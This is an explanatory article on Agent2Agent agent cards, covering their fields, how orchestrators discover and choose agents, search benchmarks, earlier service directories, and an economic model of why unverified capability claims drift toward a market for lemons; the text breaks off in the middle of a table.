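# Agent cards: how AI agents describe themselves, and how far the descriptions can be trusted

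## What is an agent card, and what does it state?

An agent card is a machine-readable file that describes an AI agent: which agent it is, which version is running, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act towards a goal, often by calling other software. That software may include another company's AI agent, and the card gives the first agent the information it needs to hand work to the second. The main format for agent cards is part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for agents to discover and call one another. *Agent Discovery in A2A*, a page of the project's documentation, likens the card to a business card. Another similarity, which the page does not mention, is that an agent's publisher writes its card, just as people write their own business cards.

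Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects, with AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organisations. IBM's competing protocol merged into it in August 2025. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide that the foundation published. Ghumare considers almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, to be wrong at the level of individual fields. For example, the discovery page with the business card gives each agent a single address in a field named `url`, which version 1.0 replaced with an ordered list of addresses.

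### A contract that needs translating

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing department runs a planning agent. A supplier sends a forty-page agreement in German, and a manager asks the agent to compare the agreement's liability terms with the company's usual ones. The planning agent can compare the terms, but it handles legal German poorly, so it looks for another agent that translates contracts.

In this exchange, the planning agent is the orchestrator, which looks for other agents, chooses among them and delegates tasks to them. The translator is the provider agent, which publishes a card and does the delegated work. (A2A's documents call the two roles "client" and "server".) *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), a security study of agent cards, describes the steps between them. The orchestrator starts with one or more addresses, which may come from a fixed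 path on the provider's web domain, from a catalogue or from a setting. It fetches the card from each address and places the card's free text in its model's context window, the text that the model works from when it produces an answer. It then uses this text to decide whether to call the translator. If it does, it sends the contract and receives the translation, and no person needs to read the card.

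A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as opaque. They work together using declared capabilities and the messages they exchange, and neither side sees the other's memory, plans or tools. A translation company has good commercial reasons to want this, since its prompts and choice of model may be most of what it has to sell. But before the first task, an orchestrator with no outside knowledge of the translator has only the card to judge it by.

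The translator's card might look like this. The company and the agent are invented, and plain words replace the web addresses a real card would have.

```json
{
  "name": "Norvik Contract Translator",
  "description": "Translates commercial contracts between German and English. Keeps clause numbers and defined terms. Accurate enough for legal use.",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Norvik Language Services",
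    "url": "address of the company's website"
  },
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "HTTPS address of the translation server",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "pushNotifications": true
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
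  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "translate-contract",
      "name": "Contract translation",
      "description": "Translates a complete contract from German into English or from English into German, with legal terms suited to the target jurisdiction.",
      "tags": ["translation", "legal", "contracts", "German", "English"],
      "examples": ["Translate this supply agreement into English and keep the clause numbers."]
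    }
  ],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "clientKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "clientKey": {} } }
  ]
}
```

An agent card is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Version 1.0 of the specification defines fourteen top-level fields and requires eight of them. The Norvik card has all eight and three of the optional ones. It omits `documentationUrl` (a link to further documentation), `iconUrl` (a link to a picture) and `signatures`. The authoritative definitions of the fields are in a separate file, which the specification's tables follow. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to those definitions, lists the same fourteen fields and marks the same eight as required.

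### Identity

Three fields deal with identity, including `name` and `description`. The `name` is a human-readable label that doesn't have to be unique under its definition, so two unrelated agents can both be called "Norvik Contract Translator". The `description` is a short text meant to help users and other agents understand the agent's purpose. The first two sentences of the Norvik description do this, but the third, "Accurate enough for legal use", is a judgement on quality. It is a self-claimed attribute, meaning anything in a card that rests only on the publisher's word.

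The `provider` field holds the name and website of the organisation behind the agent. (Here "provider" means the company, while the provider agent is the software.) The field is optional, but a publisher who fills it in must give both the name and the website. Entering a company's name does not show any connection with that company. An optional signature can link the card to the holder of a cryptographic key, but that holder is not necessarily the company.

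### Two kinds of version number

The Norvik card contains two unrelated version numbers. `version` is the translator's release number, "2.3.0". `protocolVersion`, inside the entry for the address, is the version of A2A that the server uses, "1.0".

Software can act on the protocol version with some confidence. A client must send the version it is using with each request, and a server that does not support that version must return an error. If a request has no version, the server must treat it as 0.3, the older version. This default has surprised developers who expected the latest version. One agent can offer both versions, and Ghumare's guide reproduces a sample card that lists three transport methods, each at both 1.0 and 0.3.

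The agent's own version number is much less strictly defined. Its one-line definition gives "1.0.0" as an example but no rule for which changes require a publisher to raise the number. Norvik could replace the language model underneath its translator, which might change the quality of every translation, and leave the version at "2.3.0". The card also has no standard field for the name of the underlying model.

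### Skills

A skill is one task that, according to the card, the agent can perform. Each entry under `skills` must have an `id`, a `name`, a `description` and `tags`, and may include sample requests under `examples`. The `id` must be unique among the agent's skills. The name, description, tags and examples are in ordinary language. An entry can also set its own file formats and login requirements where these differ from the rest of the agent.

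In its official definition of the field, Google Cloud calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and refers to behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at". It gives no number for "likely" and no set of tasks from which to calculate one. An agent that translates nineteen in twenty contracts correctly and one that translates twelve in twenty correctly could therefore have identical entries without breaking the format's rules.

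Publishers choose their own keywords as tags, so one company writes "legal" where another writes "contracts" or "law". Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, lists this among the remaining gaps: the protocol doesn't define what skills mean, and a language model or a routing table that the orchestrator's owner maintains still has to match tasks to agents. Because a routing agent reads the skills when it decides where to send work, Ghumare concludes that the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation.

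The A2A Protocol specification, for example, contains a sample card for a route planner that lists "advanced route planning" and an "optimal driving route" without any measure of either. This isn't dishonest, and companies routinely describe products this way. The Norvik card has a similar phrase, "legal terms suited to the target jurisdiction". Checking it would take a bilingual lawyer with the German and English texts side by side, and probably more than one contract.

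### Technical capabilities and address

The `capabilities` field lists optional features of the protocol that the server supports, such as streaming (sending partial results during the work) and push notifications (sending a message to an address the client chooses when a task changes state). The name is misleading for newcomers, because the field doesn't show whether the agent can translate. Notifications are useful for a forty-page contract that may take some time, and the Norvik card lists them as supported.

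If the card leaves out `pushNotifications` or sets it to false, the server must return a specific error to any request to set up a notification. Ghumare calls the field "a promise, not a wish list". If a card wrongly lists streaming as supported, an orchestrator can find out quickly by requesting a stream and seeing whether one arrives.

`defaultInputModes` and `defaultOutputModes` list file formats by their standard labels. To check whether the agent accepts PDFs, the orchestrator only has to look for the string "application/pdf" in the card's input modes. A server must also return an error if it receives a format it does not support.

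The card gives the agent's address in `supportedInterfaces`. Each entry there contains a web address, a transport method and a protocol version, and some include a code for routing requests when several agents share one server. The publisher lists the entries in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use. In production, the address must use an encrypted connection.

Nothing comparable exists for skills. The specification defines nine errors of its own, including ones for an unknown task, an unsupported format, an unsupported version and a missing extension, but none for work done badly. Suppose the Norvik translator turns "gross negligence" into "negligence" in the liability clause, the one clause the manager asked about. The provider agent sets the task's state itself, and the translator would still return "completed", which by definition means that the task finished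 successfully.

### What a model reads and what a program can check

The table sorts the fourteen fields by group. The fourth column shows which fields contain natural language for a model to interpret, following the classification by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues with two amendments. The last column gives checks that ordinary code can run without understanding the text.

| Group | Field | Compulsory | Free text for a model | What a program can check |
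|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | `name` | yes | yes | that the field is there |
| Identity | `description` | yes | yes | that the field is there |
| Identity | `provider` | no | yes | that it has both a name and a website |
| Version | `version` | yes | no | whether it has changed since the last visit |
| Skills | `skills` | yes | yes | that each entry has its four compulsory parts |
| Technical | `capabilities` | yes | in part | whether a feature works when tried |
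| Technical | `defaultInputModes` | yes | no | whether the file to be sent fits |
| Technical | `defaultOutputModes` | yes | no | whether the format of the result fits |
| Address | `supportedInterfaces` | yes | no | whether a server answers, and in which version |
| Access | `securitySchemes` | no | in part | whether the client has the right kind of credential |
| Access | `securityRequirements` | no | no | which credentials a call needs |
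| Access | `signatures` | no | no | whether the text matches the signature |
| Further links | `documentationUrl` | no | no | whether the link opens |
| Further links | `iconUrl` | no | no | whether the link opens |

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mark four fields as free text: `name`, `description`, `skills` and `provider`. Two other fields can also contain free text, because each protocol extension listed in `capabilities` and each login method in `securitySchemes` can include a human-readable description. The developer of the orchestrator decides how much of this text reaches the model. The developer's code may pass on only the skills, or it may paste the whole file into the prompt, in which case the model reads every string, including the version number, for which the definition prescribes no format.

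The checks in the last column are mostly checks of form. A program can confirm that the Norvik card has a skill with a description and at least one tag, and that the server accepts PDFs. It cannot confirm from the card that the server translates contracts well, or at all, even though the orchestrator's choice depends most on claims like these.

### Tool descriptions in MCP

Agent cards closely resemble the tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic by which agents call tools, which are functions such as a database search. A language model reads these descriptions when it chooses which tool to call, much as an orchestrator reads the skills in a card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues put MCP and A2A in one class for this reason. Ghumare and the A2A specification both distinguish the protocols by what they cover. MCP covers how an agent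 uses a tool, and A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. A single system often does both. For example, the Norvik translator might look up terms in a legal dictionary through MCP without this being visible to the planning agent. Because of the resemblance, experiments on tool descriptions are some guide to how models treat cards. The guide is imperfect because a tool usually performs a narrow function on inputs of a declared type, while a provider agent takes an open-ended request and makes its own plan, so the prose in a card has more to cover.

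### Conditions of access, and the missing policy

The standard fields for the terms on which an agent works are almost entirely about logging in. `securitySchemes` describes which of the standard's five authentication methods the server accepts: an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. `securityRequirements` then lists which of them a caller needs. The Norvik card and the specification's table both use that name, but the specification's sample card uses the shorter name `security`.

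The Norvik card requires an API key in the header of each request. The client has to obtain the key outside A2A, so someone at the manufacturer has probably already opened an account with Norvik, which puts a small human check on who gets the contract. Other cards may not require a key, since the fields that set this requirement are optional and a publisher can leave an agent open to any caller.

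A card can also indicate that a longer card is available to callers who have logged in. The longer card may list more skills, and the client should use it instead of the public one for the rest of the session. An agent's description can therefore depend on who requests it, and a person who inspects the public card may not see the text that a logged-in orchestrator receives.

All of this protects the provider agent from its callers, but the manufacturer also needs information about the provider. It wants to know how often the translator gets a clause wrong and whether anyone outside Norvik has measured this. It also wants to know whether Norvik keeps the contract afterwards, trains a model on it or passes it to a subcontractor, and which country the server is in. Version 1.0 has no standard field for any of this, or for prices. Separate protocols handle payment between agents.

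A publisher can answer such questions in a few places. Norvik could write "We delete all documents after 24 hours" in its description, which a model would read but no program could enforce. It could use `documentationUrl` to link to its terms of service, which an orchestrator might not open. The most promising place is the list of extensions inside `capabilities`. Anyone can define an extension, which has an identifier, an optional description, a set of parameters and a flag for whether callers must support it. A group of translation companies could agree on an extension for data retention, with the number of days as a parameter that software could read and compare. The extension would be useful mainly to orchestrators built to recognise it, and Norvik would still supply the number itself.

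The official guidance on trusting a card is similarly thin. The A2A Protocol specification recommends that clients check the server's certificate and that they verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Both recommendations concern where the card came from and whether someone altered it on the way. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues write that the specification has no binding guidance on judging whether a card is trustworthy, beyond conformance with the required structure. Their criticism is slightly too strong given these recommendations, but it seems right about judging whether an authentic card is true.

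Some systems use a shorter version of the card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents one with five fields: name, description, interfaces, version and skills. If Norvik's card went through such a system, it would lose the login requirements, the company's name and any signature, but keep the sentence "Accurate enough for legal use".

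## Why do agents need cards to find and choose one another?

The planning agent with the German supply agreement has never used a contract translator before, so it has no past results to go by. It could send the agreement to every translator it can find and compare the translations. With fifty candidates, the manufacturer would pay for fifty translations and use one, somebody would have to judge which was best, and fifty companies would have seen a confidential contract. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track*, the report on a research competition in choosing between language models, Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) consider it prohibitively expensive to query every available model.

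Reading a card costs a small fraction of a cent. An orchestrator that repeatedly uses the same few agents can build its own record of their work, and so needs their cards less.

### Three ways to get hold of a card

An orchestrator needs an address before it can fetch a card, and A2A doesn't prescribe where the address comes from. The A2A Protocol's discovery page describes three ways to get one, and a different party controls the list of candidate agents in each.

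A publisher can put the card at a fixed path on its web domain, now `/.well-known/agent-card.json` (guides from mid-2025 give the older `agent.json`). The publisher controls what the card contains and needs nobody's permission to post it. Any client that knows the domain can request the card like a web page, but a client that doesn't would have to guess, and guessing domains rarely finds one. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried 36.1 million domains and collected 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

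A registry is a searchable directory of agent cards or similar entries. Publishers register their cards with it, and a client sends a query such as "agents with an image-generation skill that support streaming". The registry's operator decides which agents to admit and which cards to return, and may show a fuller card to some clients than to others. A company could run a registry for its own departments and admit only agents that its staff have tested, while a public marketplace might admit anyone who fills in a form. A card can look identical in both, so the orchestrator's developer has to find out what checks, if any, a registry's operator makes before admitting an agent. The discovery page left registration outside the A2A protocol and defined no standard interface for queries.

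The third way is direct configuration, in which the developer writes the agents' addresses, or the cards themselves, into the orchestrator's settings. The developer controls the list, and this works well for a small set of known partners. It is probably what a cautious legal department would want for its contracts. However, the orchestrator can't find new partners this way, and when a provider changes its card, the developer may have to update the settings by hand.

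### From a thousand cards to one call

Once the orchestrator has the cards, the simplest way to choose is to paste all of them into the model's prompt and ask for the best match. Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, measured how many tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies bill for) and how much time this takes. They generated 1,000 synthetic agent cards and 250 requests, each with one card designated as the right answer, and had gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, choose. With all 1,000 cards in the prompt, an average request used 63,645 tokens and took 2.6 seconds. When a search program first cut the list to ten cards, the averages fell to 767 tokens and 0.8 seconds.

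These tests gave the model only each card's name and description, so complete cards would have made the long prompt even longer. Routing, the decision about which candidate receives a task, therefore often has three stages: a filter on structured fields, a ranking by text similarity, and a final choice by a language model.

The filter is ordinary code that removes agents that can't take the job, such as those that don't accept PDFs or require a login the orchestrator doesn't have.

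To rank the remaining cards, a search program compares the words of each card with the words of the request. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues propose extracting words from fields such as the name, description, skills, tags and examples, then adding up the weights of the words that the request and the card share. Rare words get more weight. A word that appears in *n* of the *N* cards in the index has a weight of ln((*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)) + 1. The full method also counts pairs of neighbouring words, which the example below leaves out.

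Suppose the index contains three cards. One is the Norvik card from the previous section. The other two belong to invented agents, Lexbridge and QuickTongue. Lexbridge, according to its card, "converts legal agreements from German to English and compares each clause with a bilingual clause library". The entire text of QuickTongue's card is "Translate any text between German, English and forty other languages". The planning agent searches for five words: translate, German, supply, contract, English.

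| Card | Accepts PDF | Words of the request found in the card | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik Contract Translator | yes | translate, German, supply, contract, English | 6.67 |
| QuickTongue | no | translate, German, English | 3.29 |
| Lexbridge | yes | German, English | 2.00 |

"Supply" and "contract" each appear in one card and are worth 1.69 apiece. "Translate" appears in two and is worth 1.29, and the two languages appear in all three and are worth 1.00 each. The filter removes QuickTongue because the agreement is a PDF. Norvik scores more than three times as high as Lexbridge, largely because its card shares more words with the request. Lexbridge's publisher wrote "agreements" where the request has "contract", and "converts" where it has "translate". Norvik's card contains "supply" and "translate" only in its sample request, "Translate this supply agreement into English and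 keep the clause numbers."

Many search programs use embeddings to reduce this problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "agreement" can match "contract". Embeddings would probably bring the two scores closer together, but the program would still be comparing descriptions with a request.

In the last stage, a language model reads the shortlisted cards and picks one. It may prefer Norvik for the claim "Accurate enough for legal use" or Lexbridge for its clause library. If Lexbridge translates nineteen out of twenty contracts correctly and Norvik translates twelve out of twenty correctly, the difference does not affect the filter, the ranking or the model's choice, because neither card includes these figures. The orchestrator then takes the chosen agent's address from the card, attaches its credentials and sends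 the contract.

A shortlist also has a drawback. *Cartograph* (2026), a study of tool search, points out that an agent cannot select a tool that the search leaves out. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues ran a second experiment with up to 5,000 entries and a shortlist of at most twenty, using passages from web pages in place of cards. With 100 entries, the model found a right answer every time when it was given the full list and 98% of the time when it was given the shortlist. With 5,000 entries, all 200 requests with the full list failed, at an estimated 448,000 tokens each, while the shortlist still led to a right answer in 88.5% of cases. BM25, a standard keyword formula, did about as well as the new method, at 89.5%, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a shortlist rather than from how the program scores the cards. A newer model might accept the long prompt, but the manufacturer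 would still pay for every token.

### Does a good match predict good work?

Experiments of this kind count an answer as right if its text fits the request. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) ran the agents instead. They collected 9,759 agents from three public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Google Cloud Marketplace, and could execute 7,867 of them. Each agent is listed with a name, a description, category tags and sample requests. These listings contain much the same material as A2A cards, though they are not A2A cards themselves.

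The researchers had a language model write 2,952 concrete tasks based on the agents' documentation. For each task, they used text search to pick twenty candidate agents, ran them and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as success. They dropped tasks on which all the candidates succeeded or all failed. Three annotators checked 500 of the graded runs and, in about 97% of them, agreed with the model on whether the agent had succeeded.

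Wu and colleagues then tested how well thirteen search methods could find the successful agents from their documentation. On single-agent tasks, one of the best methods, an embedding model called BGE-Large, ranked a successful agent first 37% of the time. At least one appeared in its top five 69% of the time and in its top twenty 88% of the time. An orchestrator that always called the top result would therefore have failed on most tasks, even though the list usually included a suitable agent.

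These figures may be somewhat too low, because an agent outside the twenty candidates has no test result for that task, so a search method apparently gets no credit for finding it, however good the agent is. Another design choice has the opposite effect, because agents received less credit for succeeding at something their documentation didn't mention, which ties the scores partly to the descriptions.

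A second test avoids the problem of untested agents by having the methods rank only twenty agents with known results. On a scale where ranking the agents by their actual results scores 100, a random order scored 51.0 for the first five places on concrete tasks. The best method, a ranking by GPT-5.2, scored 64.6, and one smaller model scored 48.1, slightly worse than chance. Descriptions do contain some information about performance, but even a strong model could extract only a moderate amount of it.

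Finding agents for broad goals was harder. Wu and colleagues wrote 259 such goals, including "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources", and linked each to about ten concrete tasks. No search method covered all of a goal's tasks with its first twenty agents in more than 3.4% of cases. The measure is demanding, because missing a single task counts as failure. But orchestrators often start from goals like these. For example, a person who asks for help with "the supplier contract" has not yet said whether they need translation, comparison or both.

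The researchers also tried giving the candidates a short test before choosing among them. A model wrote a few questions, the candidates answered them, and the ranking model took the quality of the answers into account. The results table hardly supports the abstract's description of the improvement as substantial. On 100 broad goals, three ranking models' scores for the top five places rose by less than one point each, and GPT-5.2's fell by 1.65. Tests may well help when the questions separate good agents from bad ones, but these gains are too small to show that a few questions are enough.

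Research on tools gives an idea of how much a poor choice harms later work. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, combined existing datasets into 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools. The best embedding model scored 33.8 out of 100 for how well it ranked its first ten tools. Requests shared far fewer words with the descriptions of the right tools than ordinary web searches share with the right passages. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 tools found by a search program instead of those picked by the dataset's makers, its success rate on one set of tasks fell by 11.4 points to 50.6%. Better search recovers some of this loss. *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) splits a request into several searches, which raised the success rate by 8 to 9% over a single search in tests on a large tool collection. Tools are easier to describe than agents, so the loss for agents could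 be larger, though neither study measured it.

The competition that Kanoulas and colleagues organised used past answers instead of descriptions. They simulated 1,131 specialist models by giving one language model access to a different collection of documents for each. Participants received the specialists' answers to about 15,000 questions and had to predict which specialists would do best on new ones. One of the six groups found that searching the individual answers worked better than merging each specialist's answers into a single profile. Using past answers is promising because they are much harder to embellish than a description, but the evidence is still thin, as only 16 of the test questions drew a relevant answer from any specialist. Someone would also have to collect thousands of answers from every candidate and keep them up to date.

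### Search across many registries

In June 2026, Google announced a more practical project, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), an open specification for publishing and finding agents, tools and similar services across organisations. Google says many platforms already have registries, but these are confined to their own ecosystems, and ARD is meant to connect them.

The case for search in *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) is much the same as the case based on token counts. Most language models now select tools by loading every description into their context, which does not scale to thousands or millions of agents. ARD moves the search to a separate service, which can use information that would take up too much room in a prompt, such as typical queries, the publisher's identity, compliance data and usage patterns. Version 0.91, dated 26 August 2026, is still a proposal.

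As the publisher, Norvik would first put a catalog file, `ai-catalog.json`, on its own domain, listing its translator as an A2A agent. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, an independent summary, explains that discovery services then crawl such catalogs, much as web search engines crawl pages. Each service must offer one function, a search that takes a request and returns a ranked list. The planning agent would ask a service for a German contract translator and receive a few entries. It would then use A2A to contact the agent it chose, and ARD would play no part in the translation.

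The design has no central registry. A catalog entry's identifier includes the publisher's domain, so nobody has to apply for a name. API Evangelist notes that a search result can refer the client to other registries, so a company could keep a private registry for its own agents and send requests it can't meet to a public one. ARD also includes checks on the publisher's identity, but they don't assess how well the agent works.

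In the month of the launch, AGNTCY's *ai catalog over directory* (2026) argued that most formats like these define a vocabulary and an envelope but leave out the hard part, the secure layer that connects entries and routes queries between organisations. AGNTCY has an interest in the matter, because it is an open-source project that develops its own agent directory. The August version of ARD partly answers the criticism with sections on a search interface and on referrals between registries. Its section on how to process a query is not binding, so ranking is still left to each service.

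Two services could therefore return different translators for the same request, and the planning agent might not be able to tell why. The services' operators would have considerable influence over which agents get work. They could also improve on the publishers' descriptions, because a service that recorded how often customers returned to Norvik would have evidence that did not come from Norvik. The specification allows for this by mentioning usage patterns, but it is not yet clear how much the services will use such evidence.

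### Earlier directories

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Reid Smith's 1980 contract net protocol used bids instead of standing descriptions. A node (one of several connected processors) that needed help announced the task to the others. Those that could do it sent back bids with details of their relevant abilities, and the first node awarded the contract to the best bidder. A bid can take account of the particular task, but a card can't because its publisher writes it before the task exists. However, this method requires a round of messages for every job. Smith's nodes were also parts of one cooperating system, so there was no incentive to exaggerate in a bid, but a company bidding for paid work has one.

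The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in the 1990s, took the approach that registries now follow. Agents registered descriptions of their services with its directory facilitator, and other agents searched them as people search the yellow pages. Each description had to use set fields and terms that both agents understood, but the facilitator did not test whether the description was true.

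Two later designs applied the idea to web services, which are programs that other programs call over the internet. UDDI, launched in 2000, was a directory in which businesses listed their contact details, industry categories and technical interfaces. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran a public version until 2006. OWL-S, published in 2004, required far more detail from advertisers, who had to describe formally what a service needs, what it returns, which conditions must hold beforehand and what changes afterwards. A program could then find a match by logical inference if both sides used compatible definitions.

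*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov et al., 2025), a history of the field, offers two explanations for why such systems never spread across the open web. The first is the burden on publishers. OWL-S belonged to the Semantic Web, a project to give web data meanings that machines could process, and adoption suffered because large groups could not easily agree on shared vocabularies and annotation was expensive. The second is that the agents of the time could not do anything valuable with the descriptions, so publishers had little reason to write them. This second explanation seems to fit UDDI too. Its listings required much less formal work than OWL-S, but in practice a programmer still had to read the entry and write the code that called the service.

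Language models have removed much of that work. A publisher can describe a service in a few ordinary sentences, and the model on the other side interprets them. Petrova and colleagues describe this as moving meaning from the data to the model. However, these descriptions are less precise. An OWL-S description of a booking service could state that the customer holds a reservation afterwards, which a program can check against the outcome, but a program can't check the prose in Norvik's card this way.

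## What happens when nobody checks the claims?

A client can test whether an agent accepts PDFs, but it usually relies on the skills listed in the card without testing them. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, calls this the cooperative-capability assumption, meaning that developers treat an advertised skill as a true and stable fact. Mittal finds that agent cards, MCP tool descriptions and a similar format from OpenAI have no field for error rates or for a claim's expiry date.

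specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a guide for publishers, adds one practical test to the usual checks of form: a second client calls the agent and confirms that at least one skill works from end to end. The Norvik translator could pass while leaving the word "gross" out of "gross negligence", because a client that can't read German would still see a reply arrive.

Some registries require even less. The key principle of A2A Registry, a community directory, is "We trust the agent card", and anyone who publishes a valid card at the standard path can register it with a single call. A card can mislead people even about whether there is an A2A agent behind it, without anyone intending to deceive. API Evangelist (2026) found that the companies 1inch, Buddy and Superset had published agent cards that describe MCP servers. In its view, such publishers wanted a machine-readable way to list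 what their services do, and the agent card was the only widely known one.

### Where good faith is reasonable

Trusting a card without checking it makes sense when the publisher gains little from exaggerating and the caller can complain to someone. Both conditions usually hold within one company. Google Cloud's *Register agents* documents a registry in which developers and orchestrators find and reuse the work of others in their organisation. If the legal department's translation agent turns out worse than its card suggests, the purchasing department can phone the colleague who wrote the card.

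This depends on the company controlling who can publish cards. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) asks what would stop a malicious program inside a company's computing cluster from publishing a card that identifies it as the payment processor. An ordinary card contains nothing that links it to the program serving it.

Partners under contract are another reasonable case. The manufacturer might have a contract with Norvik that sets a maximum error rate and promises a refund if Norvik exceeds it. The planning agent would then rely on the contract for quality and on the card only for the address and file formats. However, A2A doesn't supply the contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal infrastructure for AI, explains that the protocol has no way to attach obligations or enforcement rights to the legal person behind an agent. Somebody at the manufacturer has to negotiate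 the contract and make sure that the planning agent calls the company that signed it.

Neither safeguard exists in an open network, where anyone may publish an agent and a caller may deal with each publisher only once. The disclaimer in *a2a samples*, a collection of demonstration code for the protocol, advises developers to treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted. That advice is sensible, but an orchestrator with cards from five unknown publishers still has to choose one. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that even a correctly signed card may contain deceptive claims about the agent's ability.

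### A market for lemons

Mittal explains what happens next using the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, in which sellers know whether a car is a bad one (a "lemon") and buyers don't. Buyers will therefore pay only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars find this price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and so the price. In the worst case, this repeats until only lemons are left.

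In Mittal's version, the goods are agents and the hidden quality is reliability, the probability that an agent's result is correct. Providers are either good, with reliability *r*<sub>H</sub>, or weak, with a lower reliability, *r*<sub>L</sub>. Each provider knows its own type, but a caller sees only the card. A caller also can't see which program is running at the address. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) says it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program when others suspect them of running a different one.

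A share λ of the providers are good. A caller that can't tell the types apart can expect only the average:

ρ<sub>pool</sub> = λ*r*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)*r*<sub>L</sub>

Mittal's simulation uses reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.55 and starts with half the providers good, so the pooled value is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.735. Mittal chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them.

The model also includes a reward, which Mittal calls the trust price. It is the benefit, in fees or extra work, that a provider receives when callers believe it has a given reliability. The proofs hold for any reward that rises with perceived reliability. The simplest equals the perceived reliability, so a provider earns 0.92 if callers think it is good and 0.55 if they think it is weak. The gain from passing as good, which Mittal calls *g*, is then 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37.

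Finally, Mittal assumes that making a claim takes no effort and that nobody verifies it. This fits the free text of a card well, since Norvik can type "accurate enough for legal use" as easily as Lexbridge can, however good or bad their translations are.

### Why no wording separates good from weak

Mittal's first theorem is that, under these assumptions, no claim can separate good providers from weak ones in equilibrium. An equilibrium here is a state in which callers' beliefs are correct given how providers behave, and no provider can gain by changing its behaviour.

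The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that Lexbridge is good, Norvik is weak, and two wordings are in use. Callers have learned that agents advertising "court-grade translation" have a reliability of 0.92 and that agents advertising "everyday translation" have a reliability of 0.55. Norvik uses the second wording and earns 0.55, but it could switch to the first without losing anything and earn 0.92, because callers judge by the wording and can't see who is behind it. Norvik gains from the change, so the original state was not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to any pair of wordings that callers value differently, so in equilibrium all wordings must produce the same belief. The only belief consistent with the facts is the average, 0.735.

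A longer or more technical description doesn't solve this problem. If Lexbridge adds "uses a bilingual clause library", Norvik can add the same claim. The claim would help only if it were harder for Norvik to make than for Lexbridge.

Callers in this model are sceptical and discount every card to the average. An orchestrator that takes cards at face value does worse, because it would expect a correct result 92% of the time from any provider with the right wording and get one 73.5% of the time. A weak provider would also gain the full 0.37 by copying the wording, so the incentive to exaggerate is, if anything, stronger when callers are trusting.

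### Why providers stop investing

So far the mix of providers has been fixed. Mittal then lets each provider choose whether to pay a cost, κ, to become good. A translator might pay for a better model, a terminology database and a lawyer to test the output.

Suppose κ is 0.10. One provider among many has almost no effect on the average, so callers credit it with 0.735 whether it invests or not. It earns 0.635 if it invests and 0.735 if it doesn't. Every provider faces the same comparison, so none invests. As the share of good providers falls from a half to a quarter, the pooled value drops to about 0.64. When the share reaches zero, every agent's reliability and earnings are both 0.55. No provider can improve this alone, but providers and customers would all be better off if every provider invested. Callers would then credit each provider with 0.92, and each would keep 0.82 after costs.

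Good providers may also leave. If Lexbridge can earn the equivalent of 0.80 by selling directly to law firms, it has no reason to stay in an open market that pays 0.735. Once the good providers have left, callers expect 0.55 from those that remain. With many levels of quality instead of two, each departure can lower the average enough to cause the next, as in Akerlof's original case. But if the outside offer were worth only 0.70, existing good providers would stay and accept the average. The market would then survive with both types, though providers would still have an incentive to cut quality.

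### The condition for honest claims

Mittal's second theorem gives the condition under which honest claims can survive. It adds to the model a credential that callers can verify, such as a pass in a real test. A good provider pays *c*<sub>H</sub> to obtain it. A weak provider pays an extra *c*, because faking competence on a real test is harder than showing it.

The credential separates good providers from weak ones only if weak providers prefer to go without it. A weak provider earns *r*<sub>L</sub> without the credential and *r*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub> − *c* with it, so it stays honest if the total cost of faking, *c*<sub>H</sub> + *c*, is greater than the gain, *g*. The credential must also be worthwhile for good providers, so *c*<sub>H</sub> must be no greater than *g*. If the credential costs a good provider nothing, the only remaining condition is that faking competence costs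 more than it gains (*c* > *g*).

The table works this out for a credential that costs a good provider 0.05.

| Provider | Earnings with the credential | Earnings without it | Better choice |
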